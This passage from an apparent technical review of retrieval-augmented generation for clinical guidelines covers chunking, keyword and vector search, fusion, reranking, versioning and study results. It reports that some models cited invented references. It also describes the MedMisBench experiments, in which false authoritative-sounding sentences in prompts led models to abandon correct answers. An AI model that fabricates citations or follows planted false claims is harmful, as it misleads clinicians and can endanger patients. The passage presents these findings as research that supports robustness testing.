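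In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) published a complete pipeline, including the code, the passages and a log of every search. They used it to answer questions about one German guideline on mouth cancer. The table lists their settings and a typical sign of trouble at each step.

| Step | Setting | How failure shows |
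|---|---|---|
| Choose the guideline | One document of 156 pages, version of March 2021 | The answer matches advice that has since changed |
| Extract the text | PyMuPDF, a program that reads PDF files | Numbers from a table appear without their row or column labels |
| Split it into passages | About 400 tokens each, with 64 overlapping | A recommendation arrives without its exception |
| Search by meaning | bge-m3, an open multilingual embedding model | Passages concern a related treatment, but the wrong one |
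| Search by keyword | BM25, a standard formula | The search misses text that uses a synonym |
| Merge the two lists | Reciprocal-rank fusion | The right passage is high in one list but not in the merged top 20 |
| Rerank | The top 20, with a second model | The right passage is in the top 20 but not in the top five |
| Insert | The five best passages | The right passage is in the prompt, but the answer is still wrong |

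With such a log, a developer can trace a wrong answer to the first step where the needed text went missing. In this pipeline, the five inserted passages included 92% of the guideline sections the team had marked as the right sources.

### Choosing the collection

A collection can be a single guideline, a national set of guidelines or a broader library. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE, the UK's main guideline body, and kept the 300 full clinical guidelines. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a library of 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus statements.

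A broad collection covers more questions, but it also contains more passages that look relevant and aren't. In their review, Patel and colleagues found that narrow, well-curated collections did better on questions tied to a guideline. One successful system for prostate cancer testing used 239 pages of guidelines, and another, for heart attacks and related conditions, used a single document. These comparisons are between separate studies that used different models and questions. Tests of one-guideline systems also tend to include only questions that the guideline answers, whereas hospital staff would ask about other things too.

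Labels let a search cover only the relevant part of a broad collection. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tagged every passage with its guideline and section for this purpose. But if the program chooses the wrong label, for example by filing a question about valve disease under atrial fibrillation, the search skips the right passage and no later step can recover it.

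### Extracting text and tables

Most guidelines come as PDFs, which are designed to preserve the look of a page. An extraction program may run two columns together or turn a dosing table into a string of unlabeled numbers. Vach and colleagues found unreadable tables among the retrieval failures. These errors are easy to overlook because the surrounding prose is usually extracted well.

The best remedy is to get the guideline in a structured format from its publisher. Lewis and colleagues obtained NICE's documents as XML, in which tags mark the headings, lists and tables, and converted them to Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps this structure. Where only a PDF exists, someone may have to enter the tables by hand. Masimov and colleagues did this for the tables, figures and boxes they used from four European heart guidelines, and checked each one against the original page. These and the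 guidelines' prose made up 627 records. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* reports turning a hepatitis C guideline's tables of drug interactions into text lists.

Manual entry takes experts' time and has to be repeated for each new version of the guideline. It may still be worth doing for tables of doses and thresholds, since doctors are likely to look these up. At the least, a developer should compare a sample of extracted tables with the PDF before building anything on them.

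### Splitting the guideline into passages

Passages that are too long cover several topics and match no question well, while passages that are too short lose the conditions that limit a recommendation. Overlap can keep a sentence near a boundary whole in one of the two passages. In Vollmer and colleagues' pipeline, each full passage starts about 336 tokens after the previous one and shares 64 tokens with it.

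The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length, but following the guideline's headings works better. Lewis and colleagues split the text at the main headings, then divided passages above 600 tokens and merged those below 200 with a neighbour, which gave 10,195 passages. In sleep medicine, Patel and colleagues report that 512-token passages aligned with the table of contents worked better than passages cut from the raw text. Retrieval had initially lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by 7.1%. With the aligned passages and a combined keyword and vector search, the loss disappeared, and accuracy on clinical cases rose by an average of 6.1%. The study made both changes at once, so the headings may account for only part of the improvement.

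*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) better isolated the effect of the splitting method. It compared four pipelines that were identical except for that method, using 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. Accuracy was 50% with fixed-length passages and 87% with an adaptive method. The adaptive method started a new passage when the next sentence differed too much in meaning from the current passage, or when the passage reached 500 words, and gave each passage a short machine-written heading.

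The large gap may not be due to topic boundaries alone. The fixed-length passages stopped at 1,000 characters, while the adaptive ones could run to 500 words, or roughly 3,000 characters, so five adaptive passages could hold up to three times as much text. Only the adaptive passages had the added headings. The model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, is also old, and a current one might handle fragments better.

Recommendation tables can be split more finely. Masimov and colleagues made one passage for each recommendation, keeping its strength and level of evidence attached, and compared these with passages that held a whole table. The finer split produced 1,035 passages instead of 525. A single recommendation is easy to match to a question, but it may make little sense without the surrounding text. To supply that text, a method called small-to-big searches small passages and then inserts the larger section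 each came from. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) chose it as the best of three options. The other two, plain splitting and a sliding window, differed by no more than 0.4 on any reported figure, so small changes in how the text is split may matter little.

### Keyword and vector indexes

An index lets a program find passages without searching the whole collection for every question. A vector index stores an embedding of each passage and ranks passages by cosine similarity to the question, which is also how Medprompt chooses exemplars. A vector index can match "painful urination" to "dysuria" even though they share no words. A keyword index matches the words themselves, so it suits searches for drug names, gene names and recommendation numbers.

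BM25, the usual keyword formula, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of *N* passages, a word that occurs in *n* of them has the weight

ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5) + 1)

Among the 10,195 NICE passages, a drug name found in 10 would have a weight of 6.9, while a common word found in 5,000 would have a weight of 0.7. BM25 also adds less to the score each time a word is repeated and adjusts for passage length.

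Vach and colleagues compared the two kinds of index on 384 questions. A language model had written each question from one passage, and a search succeeded if it returned that passage among the top five results. BM25 succeeded for 82.0% of the questions, bge-m3 for 78.4%, OpenAI's larger embedding model for 74.7%, and an older multilingual model for 34.1%. The gap between BM25 and bge-m3 could be chance, and the test probably favours keywords, because a question written from a passage tends to reuse its words more reliably than a question a doctor asks from memory. Even so, BM25 is a strong baseline that needs little computing power and runs on a hospital's own machines.

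Training an embedding model on clinical text can improve vector search. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 400,000 documents from a German hospital. A language model wrote questions about short passages, and the researchers trained the embedding model to match about 8.8 million questions to their passages. Training took about eight days on one powerful graphics processor. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top, rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

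Most of the tuned embedding model's advantage disappeared once a filter narrowed the search. A model-graded score measured whether the retrieved text covered the expected answer. The tuned model raised this score from 0.77 to 0.86 when the system could search every patient's documents, but only from 0.93 to 0.94 when the search was limited to the right patient's documents. Filtering the collection may therefore be an easier first step than training a new embedding model.

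These were patient records, which are full of local abbreviations, so the gain may not carry over to the edited prose of a guideline. The bge-m3 model, which did well on Vach and colleagues' guidelines, scored only 0.11 on the records. However, Patel and colleagues report that biomedical embeddings generally beat OpenAI's general-purpose ones. In one laryngeal cancer system, a tuned embedding model and a better method of splitting the text together raised retrieval accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90. A hospital can find out which embedding model works best on its own documents by testing each with a few dozen questions whose source passages it already knows.

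### Forming the query

The simplest query is the user's question, unchanged. This works for "What is the recommended safety margin?" but less well for a full case history, where most of the words are irrelevant to the decision. *BLUEmed* (2026), a system for finding errors in clinical notes, uses a language model to break each note into three to five short queries, each about one diagnosis, drug or treatment.

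Another option is to have the model write a provisional answer, then search for text that resembles it. For the man with painful urination, the answer might contain the textbook's word, "pyuria". However, if the model wrongly answers lupus, the search will return passages about lupus. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices* nevertheless includes this method in its recommended pipeline.

Rewriting queries doesn't always help. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) reports that removing query rewriting from an eye-care system raised its overall score from 0.552 to 0.557. Answers became more complete but scored worse on communication. The original question should therefore stay in the comparison, and the log should record both the question and the rewritten query.

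### Rank fusion and reranking

Keyword and vector search each return a ranked list. Adding their scores makes little sense, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 while a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Reciprocal-rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions. If a passage has rank *r*₁ in one list and *r*₂ in the other, its fused score is

1/(60 + *r*₁) + 1/(60 + *r*₂)

A passage ranked third in both lists scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. A passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so it ranks lower. The constant 60 favors agreement between the lists by shrinking the differences between top positions. Without it, the scores would be 0.67 and 1.10, and the second passage would rank higher.

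The same preference can rank a passage too low when only one method finds it. If BM25 ranks a passage first because it contains a rare drug name, but the passage is missing from the vector list, it scores 1/61 = 0.0164, which is less than the 0.0182 scored by a passage ranked 50th in both lists. Developers can reduce this risk by giving one method more weight (*BLUEmed* weights vector search by 0.5 and keyword search by 0.3) or by passing more candidates to the next step.

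Reranking uses a cross-encoder, which processes the question and the passage together. It can detect, for example, that a passage recommends a treatment only after surgery when the question concerns patients who can't have surgery. An embedding model processes the two texts separately, which is fast because the passage vectors are computed in advance. The cross-encoder has to run once for every question-passage pair, so Vollmer and colleagues used it only on the top 20 passages.

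Removing the reranker from the eye-care system lowered accuracy from 0.619 to 0.582, the clearest loss among the parts its developers tested. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers weaker evidence for reranking. Only 44 of its 500 passages kept their original rank, but a random shuffle would also have moved most of them, so this doesn't show that the new order was better.

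### Inserting passages and requiring citations

Inserting more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds irrelevant text. In Lewis and colleagues' system, the right passage ranked first for 81% of queries and in the top ten for 99.1%. Vollmer and colleagues insert five passages, about 2,000 tokens in total. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* describes a prompt with 20 passages of up to about 2,048 tokens each, or at most roughly 41,000 in total.

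Each passage should carry a label with the guideline's name, version and section, and the prompt should require that label after every recommendation. A program can then check that each cited label was in the prompt. Models don't always comply. Vollmer and colleagues' measure of whether citations pointed to inserted text ranged from 51% to 89% across five models. A valid label also doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim, so the reader needs a link to the passage.

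Some systems also check content automatically. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer from memory, split each answer into single claims, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compare every guideline claim with the five closest passages. The system then rewrote the claims the checker rejected. Human reviewers found that 284 of the checker's 606 initial rejections concerned real errors and 235 were the checker's mistakes. Another 50 came from differences between sources, and 37 from differences between guideline versions. Such a check can catch errors, but it needs to be audited before it is used to rewrite medical advice.

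### Refusing when nothing relevant turns up

A ranked search returns its best matches even when none of them answers the question, so the system needs a rule for when to report that the guideline doesn't cover it. Fused scores don't work for this, because a passage at the top of both lists always gets 0.0328, however poor the match. The reranker's score is more useful because it depends on the text. A developer can run one set of questions that the guideline answers and another that it doesn't, then choose a cutoff score that separates them reasonably well.

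A high cutoff produces needless refusals, and a low one lets the model answer from loosely related text. The prompt can also tell the model to refuse if the passages don't contain the answer. Vollmer and colleagues asked their models to admit uncertainty, but they inserted five passages for every question and drew all their questions from the guideline. They therefore didn't test how the system would behave when the guideline has no answer.

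### Searching more than once

The methods described so far search once per question. *TCM-DiffRAG*, a system for traditional Chinese medicine, contrasts this with methods that break a hard question into steps or let the model direct the search as an agent. An agent reads the first passages, identifies what is missing, writes a new query and repeats until it has enough information or reaches a limit. For example, a question about drug treatment for a patient with poor kidney function might need one search to find the recommended drug, then another for that drug's use in kidney disease.

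Repeated search could help where a guideline spreads the relevant text over several chapters, which Vach and colleagues also list among the causes of failed retrieval. However, it adds at least one model call per round and takes longer, and an error in the first round may misdirect the later ones. There is little direct evidence for repeated search on clinical guidelines. As with panels of models, a fair test needs equal budgets, so three rounds that insert 15 passages in total should be compared with a single search that also inserts 15.

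### Putting the whole guideline in the prompt

A short collection may not need a search if it all fits in the prompt. The NICE guidelines average 9,611 words each, or about 13,000 tokens at a typical 1.3 tokens per word, which many current models accept easily. All 300 would come to nearly four million tokens, too many for most models. At 500 words a page, the German mouth cancer guideline would take about 100,000 tokens, fifty times as many as five passages.

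Putting the whole guideline in the prompt keeps splitting and ranking errors from excluding the right recommendation, and it lets the model connect distant chapters. But the model has to find one sentence among tens of thousands of words, and garbled tables stay garbled. Cost depends on prompt caching, in which the provider stores the processed guideline and charges less to reuse it. Vach and colleagues expect that caching and longer prompts may make retrieval unnecessary for a small number of documents, though they didn't test this. Patient records are harder to handle this way because, as Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, clinical notes often exceed even extended prompt limits.

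For a single guideline, the long prompt is worth trying first because it takes an afternoon to set up and provides a baseline for the retrieval system. With many guidelines, the two methods can be combined by using search to pick the guideline and then including all of it, or a whole chapter, in the prompt.

### New versions, conflicts and local protocols

Vollmer and colleagues ran their pipeline in July 2026 on a guideline from March 2021. That is fair in a benchmark because the answer key came from the same version, but it also means a high score can't show whether the advice is still current. Lewis and colleagues' copy of the NICE guidelines dates from 16 July 2025, so it doesn't include any later changes.

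Adding a new version without deleting the old one can be worse than doing nothing. The two versions use much the same wording, so a search is likely to return both, and neither BM25 nor cosine similarity prefers the newer text. The cardiology library described above has guidelines from 2012 to 2024, a span in which some documents have probably replaced others. A safe update has four parts:

1. Check each publisher for changes on a fixed schedule, and give one person responsibility for it.
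2. Remove every passage of the old version from the live index before adding the new one.
3. Keep the old version in an archive, so that staff can trace what an earlier answer relied on.
4. Rerun a fixed set of test questions, including some whose answers have changed.

Questions whose answers changed in the updated guideline matter most, because the model may still give the old recommendation it learned in training, even with the new passage in the prompt.

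Two current guidelines can also disagree. The cardiology library includes guidelines from both American and European societies, and a search ranks passages by how well they fit the question, regardless of which society's guidelines the hospital follows. If the hospital has a preferred source, a filter should limit the first search to it. If it doesn't, the prompt should tell the model to give both recommendations, each with its publisher and date. Otherwise the model may blend them into advice that neither society gives.

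Local protocols usually take priority on matters such as antibiotic choice, which depends on local resistance. If the search misses a local protocol, the model probably can't recall it from memory. Lewis and colleagues describe a cautious design that another team built for University College London Hospitals, in which the model may only quote sentences from the hospital's own guidelines. This prevents it from inventing a recommendation, but also from combining two or adapting one to a patient. In testing it found all the critical information, though only in six small documents. Because a local protocol has no outside publisher to announce a revision, the department that changes it also has to update the index.

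## Measuring what retrieval adds and when it does harm

An accuracy score measures only whether answers are correct. Once a retrieval system is running, its owner also needs to measure whether the search found the right passage, whether the model used it, and whether the cited text supports the answer.

Suppose the search for the man with painful urination returns five passages, two of which explain that chlamydia produces white cells in the urine and a negative routine culture. The model cites three passages, including one of those two, and answers chlamydia. The search had a precision of 40%, the model used half of the relevant passages, and a third of its citations were relevant. The answer is right, but the model may have known it anyway, and only a second run without the passages can show whether retrieval made a difference. The citation after the word "chlamydia" might also point to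 a passage about lupus, in which case a doctor who checked it would find no support for a correct answer.

A system can retrieve a withdrawn recommendation, repeat it accurately and cite it properly, and still give wrong advice.

### The same model with and without the guideline

Vollmer and colleagues tested five models on 50 questions, with and without the five passages that the search returned for each question. Three clinicians and a medical informatician developed the questions, which covered 17 topics in the German mouth cancer guideline, and reviewers took the reference answers from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer made none of the tested models, graded the answers without information about which ones had used retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, which included any claim that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

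| Model | Accuracy without the guideline | Accuracy with it | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination | Gain on 25 extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% | 1.24 |
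| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% | 0.64 |
| All five | | | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% | 1.11 |

The retriever placed the right section among the top five passages 92% of the time, and retrieval cut the number of answers containing a hallucination from 106 out of 250 to 10. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a scale that ends at 5, but the gains for the two strongest models were small enough to be due to chance. Those models scored above 4 without retrieval, so they had less room to improve.

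The last column makes the difference between weak and strong models less certain. On 25 further questions, which two surgeons checked against the guideline, DeepSeek gained as much as Mistral, and GPT-5's gain was statistically significant. In a small trial on a second guideline, about jaw damage from drugs that slow bone loss, the average gain was 1.07. A strong model can therefore still benefit from retrieval when questions depend on details it would otherwise get wrong.

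Vollmer and colleagues also skipped the search for one model, DeepSeek, and gave it the right section directly. It scored 4.96 with no hallucinations, compared with 4.44 when the text came from the search. The search results usually included the right section, so irrelevant passages alongside it may have caused some of the remaining errors.

The starting hallucination rate of 42% probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. The prompt asked every model for recommendation grades where possible, and 17 of the 50 questions were about such grades or the strength of a recommendation, so a model without the guideline would often have had to guess. The rate also depends on how hallucinations are defined. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's answers, and Vollmer and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable. The fall in the hallucination rate is better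 supported than its starting level because it occurred in all five models.

### When raters can tell which answers used retrieval

Three surgeons also rated the answers. To hide which answers had used the guideline, Vollmer and colleagues removed citations and mentions of the guideline's version from all of them. They then asked the surgeons to guess which answers had used retrieval. The surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with 50% expected by chance. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the answers with retrieval were recognisably more complete and better grounded in the guideline.

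Raters who expect retrieval to help may score answers that use it more generously. Ratings drifted between the first and second rounds, from an average of 3.80 to 4.78 for a GPT-5 chatbot with the guideline uploaded.

Because blinding had failed, Vollmer and colleagues ranked their evidence by how little it depended on judgment. They put figures calculated from the search logs first, then Claude's hallucination flags, and treated Claude's accuracy scores and the surgeons' ratings as supporting evidence. The surgeons' ratings gave a similar gain of 0.61. Claude's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.81), but Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that Claude could share the same bias, so the agreement doesn't make it independent.

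This ranking is reasonable, but the most objective figures are the least informative about whether the answers were right. The logs show that the search worked and that most citations pointed to text in the prompt. Without retrieval, no citation could do this, because the prompts contained no passages. The evidence that retrieval made answers more accurate still comes from graders.

Automated graders tend to prefer long answers, but this bias is unlikely to explain the accuracy gain. Retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, and the gain was still 0.48 points after adjustment for length. Other researchers could avoid much of the blinding problem by asking questions with a single checkable answer, such as a dose or a safety margin, because a rater's expectations have little effect on whether a number matches.

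### Searching the wider medical literature

Earlier work focused on the final answer. MIRAGE, a 2024 benchmark, measured accuracy over large sets of medical questions. Its companion toolkit, MedRAG, searched PubMed, Wikipedia, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. Kim, Sohn and colleagues cite that work in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) among the studies suggesting that retrieval can lower accuracy. They point out that such benchmarks give little insight into where a system fails.

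Kim and colleagues used the MedRAG toolkit with clinical guidelines added to its collection, and had 18 medical experts examine each stage. The experts made 80,502 judgments on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages. Both models date from 2024, so current models may handle poor passages better.

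The search did badly. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported an essential point in the reference answer.

| Search result | All questions | Patient questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 22% | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Essential points covered by the 16 passages | 33% | 40% | 26% |

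Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker exam results to the long case histories, which give the search many details to match. The difference in source material helps explain the contrast with Vollmer and colleagues' 92%. Their search covered a single guideline, and every question came from it. MedRAG searches tens of millions of passages, and the questions were not written to fit them.

The models then chose poorly from what they received. Of about 3.5 relevant passages per question, GPT-4o cited 1.8 on average, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. Of Llama's references, 37.8% didn't come from the passages, and Kim and colleagues could not verify 77.2% of those. Many had invented titles or authors.

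The answers got slightly worse on every measure.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Individual statements that were correct | Down 1.6 points | Down 1.9 points |
| Answers with every essential point | Down 2.5 points | Down 2.5 points |
| Essential points included | Down 0.4 points | Down 5.4 points |
| Accuracy on the full exam-style set | 71.1% → 70.5% | 49.4% → 45.8% |

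Most of these losses are small. GPT-4o's 6-point fall is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on whether a statement was factual. The results show fairly clearly that standard retrieval didn't help these models on these questions, but they are weaker evidence that it made GPT-4o worse.

Results for individual points help explain the losses. When no passage supported an essential point, Llama included it 51.3% of the time without retrieval but only 44.8% with it. The passages apparently led the model to omit points it would otherwise have included. When a passage did support the point and Llama cited it, coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This second comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retrieval, since a model that cites a passage is likely to repeat what it contains.

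Kim and colleagues describe several errors of this kind. GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the case. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, which the retrieved studies repeatedly gave as the standard dose. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. A question about how long this year's flu lasts produced an answer about the length of the flu season.

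### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model sees them. Existing models did this poorly, with GPT-4o recognising only 32% of the relevant passages. After training on the experts' judgments, Llama recognised 66%, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. The second was to search with the model's own provisional answer, which raised the share of relevant passages on MedQA from 13% to 32%, as judged by the trained filter.

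The table shows Llama's accuracy with 32 passages. MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA are harder exam sets.

| Test | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Retrieval with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The remedies mattered most on MedQA, where they turned a loss into a gain. On MedMCQA, standard retrieval already accounted for 9.2 of the 12 points gained. With both remedies, GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three tests, where it was already doing well. Kim and colleagues' largest reported gains come from the best of six settings for the number of passages. They compared those settings on the test questions, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller gains.

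Changing the search method helped less reliably. Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model, and neither was consistently best across the five tests. The two remedies generally helped with both search methods. They advise trying retrieval on a small validation set before adopting it, and perhaps eventually searching only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient.

### Guideline questions and hospital records

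Retrieval can still help a strong reasoning model. Patel and colleagues report that it raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 78.9% to 94.7% on questions about acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Those percentages would match 30 and 36 correct answers out of 38, so the gain may be only six questions.

In another study from their review, retrieval lowered accuracy on 2,000 cases from hospital records. This test is larger, so chance affects its result less, but the two studies also used different tasks. The answer to a question about a guideline is usually in the guideline, so a good search can find it. With a hospital record, much of what matters, such as the patient's symptoms and test results, is already in the prompt. The model has to interpret those findings, and general passages about similar conditions may distract it.

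Patel and colleagues found that retrieval did not consistently help larger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, so a model's strength is not enough to predict whether retrieval will help. A hospital planning to use one system for both guideline questions and patient records should measure the gain from retrieval separately for each.

### General models against clinical retrieval tools

Doctors can also use retrieval through finished products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions using medical literature and reference material. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outscored both products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of that study, tested older models and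 did not include physician ratings.

The published study used three tests. The first was 500 MedQA questions. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini led with 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The second was 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. The third was 100 questions that clinicians had asked a GPT chatbot at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them, and three physicians rated each answer.

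| System | HealthBench | Physicians' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The physicians gave Google's AI Overviews, the free summaries above its search results, a score of 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools, although they often disagreed by a point on individual answers. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84, and UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or hallucinations.

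The reviewers had serious objections to the first version. OpenAI had created the HealthBench benchmark, as well as both the model that graded the answers and the model that scored highest. The general models might have seen the public test questions in training. The team had also used the general models through APIs but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions could affect the answers.

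The team added the physician test in response, using questions that had never been public. It also replaced the single HealthBench grader with a vote of the three general models that the study tested. One reviewer still considered the method circular for that reason, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team said it had to use the clinical tools' websites because the tools had no public API. The reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the team declined because clinicians experience both as part of the product.

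*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the companies objected after publication. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging contaminated benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal's policies required. UpToDate criticised the small sample. Outsiders can't reproduce that sample because the team published only examples of the clinicians' questions.

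The contamination objection doesn't apply to the physician test, but UpToDate's criticism does. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, raised another problem with Spichak that also applies, which is that general models write more fluently and so have an advantage in overall ratings. The choice of questions may also have favored the general models, since clinicians had already decided to ask a GPT chatbot rather than consult a reference tool. OpenEvidence did better in a later preprint, but the company helped develop the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

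These results don't measure what retrieval adds, because the team switched on search tools for the general models in every run. The clinical tools' underlying models may also be weaker, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how those tools work. The answers also differed in length, layout and how often the system refused. The ranking depends on the task too, since clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error in the NOHARM test of consultation plans. To isolate the effect of retrieval, someone would have to run OpenEvidence's model on the same questions with search switched off, which probably only the company can do.

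### Irrelevant, outdated and false passages

A stronger model seems better at ignoring irrelevant text. In Kim and colleagues' study, 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements were correct when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figure fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

Outdated passages are harder to study, and Vollmer and colleagues' benchmark could not detect them. Experiments with false statements give some idea of the risk, because an outdated threshold looks as official in the prompt as a current one.

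In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how false medical information in a prompt affects a model's answers. They took 10,932 questions from five existing datasets and had a model write a false sentence supporting each wrong option. In one example, a claim about a threshold, attributed to an authority, led a model to switch from the correct management of a melanoma to the wrong option that the claim supported.

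Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the prompt included one such sentence. The models abandoned 51.5% of their originally correct answers. Official-sounding rules were the most harmful.

| Type of false statement | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| **By apparent source** | |
| A guideline or hospital document | 69.5% |
| A plain statement of fact | 65.2% |
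| The patient's own belief | 18.5% |
| **By content (selected types)** | |
| An invented exception or contraindication | 64.1% |
| A false threshold or reference value | 60.9% |
| A striking but irrelevant detail | 20.9% |

Retrieval can correct outdated knowledge only if the model follows the retrieved passage over what it learned in training, but this also lets a false or withdrawn passage override a correct answer. This is a particular problem when retrieving guidelines, because the passages consist largely of rules, thresholds and exceptions from an authority.

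These figures don't show how often retrieval does harm, because Zhou and colleagues put the false sentences directly into the prompt, and each sentence supported a specific wrong option, which few real passages would do. Reviewers judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of 89 sampled items, so a few of the changed answers may have been reasonable. But a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 responses to misleading prompts and found 34 that adopted the false claim, reached a wrong answer and could have caused serious harm.

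When Zhou and colleagues included a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others in the same prompt, average accuracy recovered to 70.5%, almost its normal level. The models still got 18.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong, though new right answers on other questions offset these losses. The lost answers are another reason to delete old versions from the index.

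High exam scores don't guarantee resistance to false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, scored 83.5% on the original questions but lost 65.0% of its right answers after a single false sentence. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly more resistant and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly less so.

Warning the model that the added context might be false or outdated reduced the losses by 10 to 14 points in three models. Letting the model search for evidence and check its sources had a larger effect. On a set of especially hard questions, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. A hospital can run a similar test by planting a few withdrawn recommendations in a copy of its index and counting how many appear in the answers.

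## Deciding whether to fine-tune

Some errors remain even when the prompt contains the right passage. A model may keep choosing invalid billing codes, confuse a hospital's own categories, or misread a type of image that was rare in its training data. Fine-tuning can correct such errors, sometimes with fewer than a hundred labelled examples, but it is less reliable for improving a model's general medical ability.

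### Ways to change the weights

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of a model's training, this time on research papers, guidelines or medical textbooks. This takes a lot of text and computation, and the gains can be small. *MedS3* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites MMed-Llama3, whose developers trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on 25.5 billion more tokens for a gain of only about five points.

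Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as a clinical note and its billing codes. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

−log P(correct output | input)

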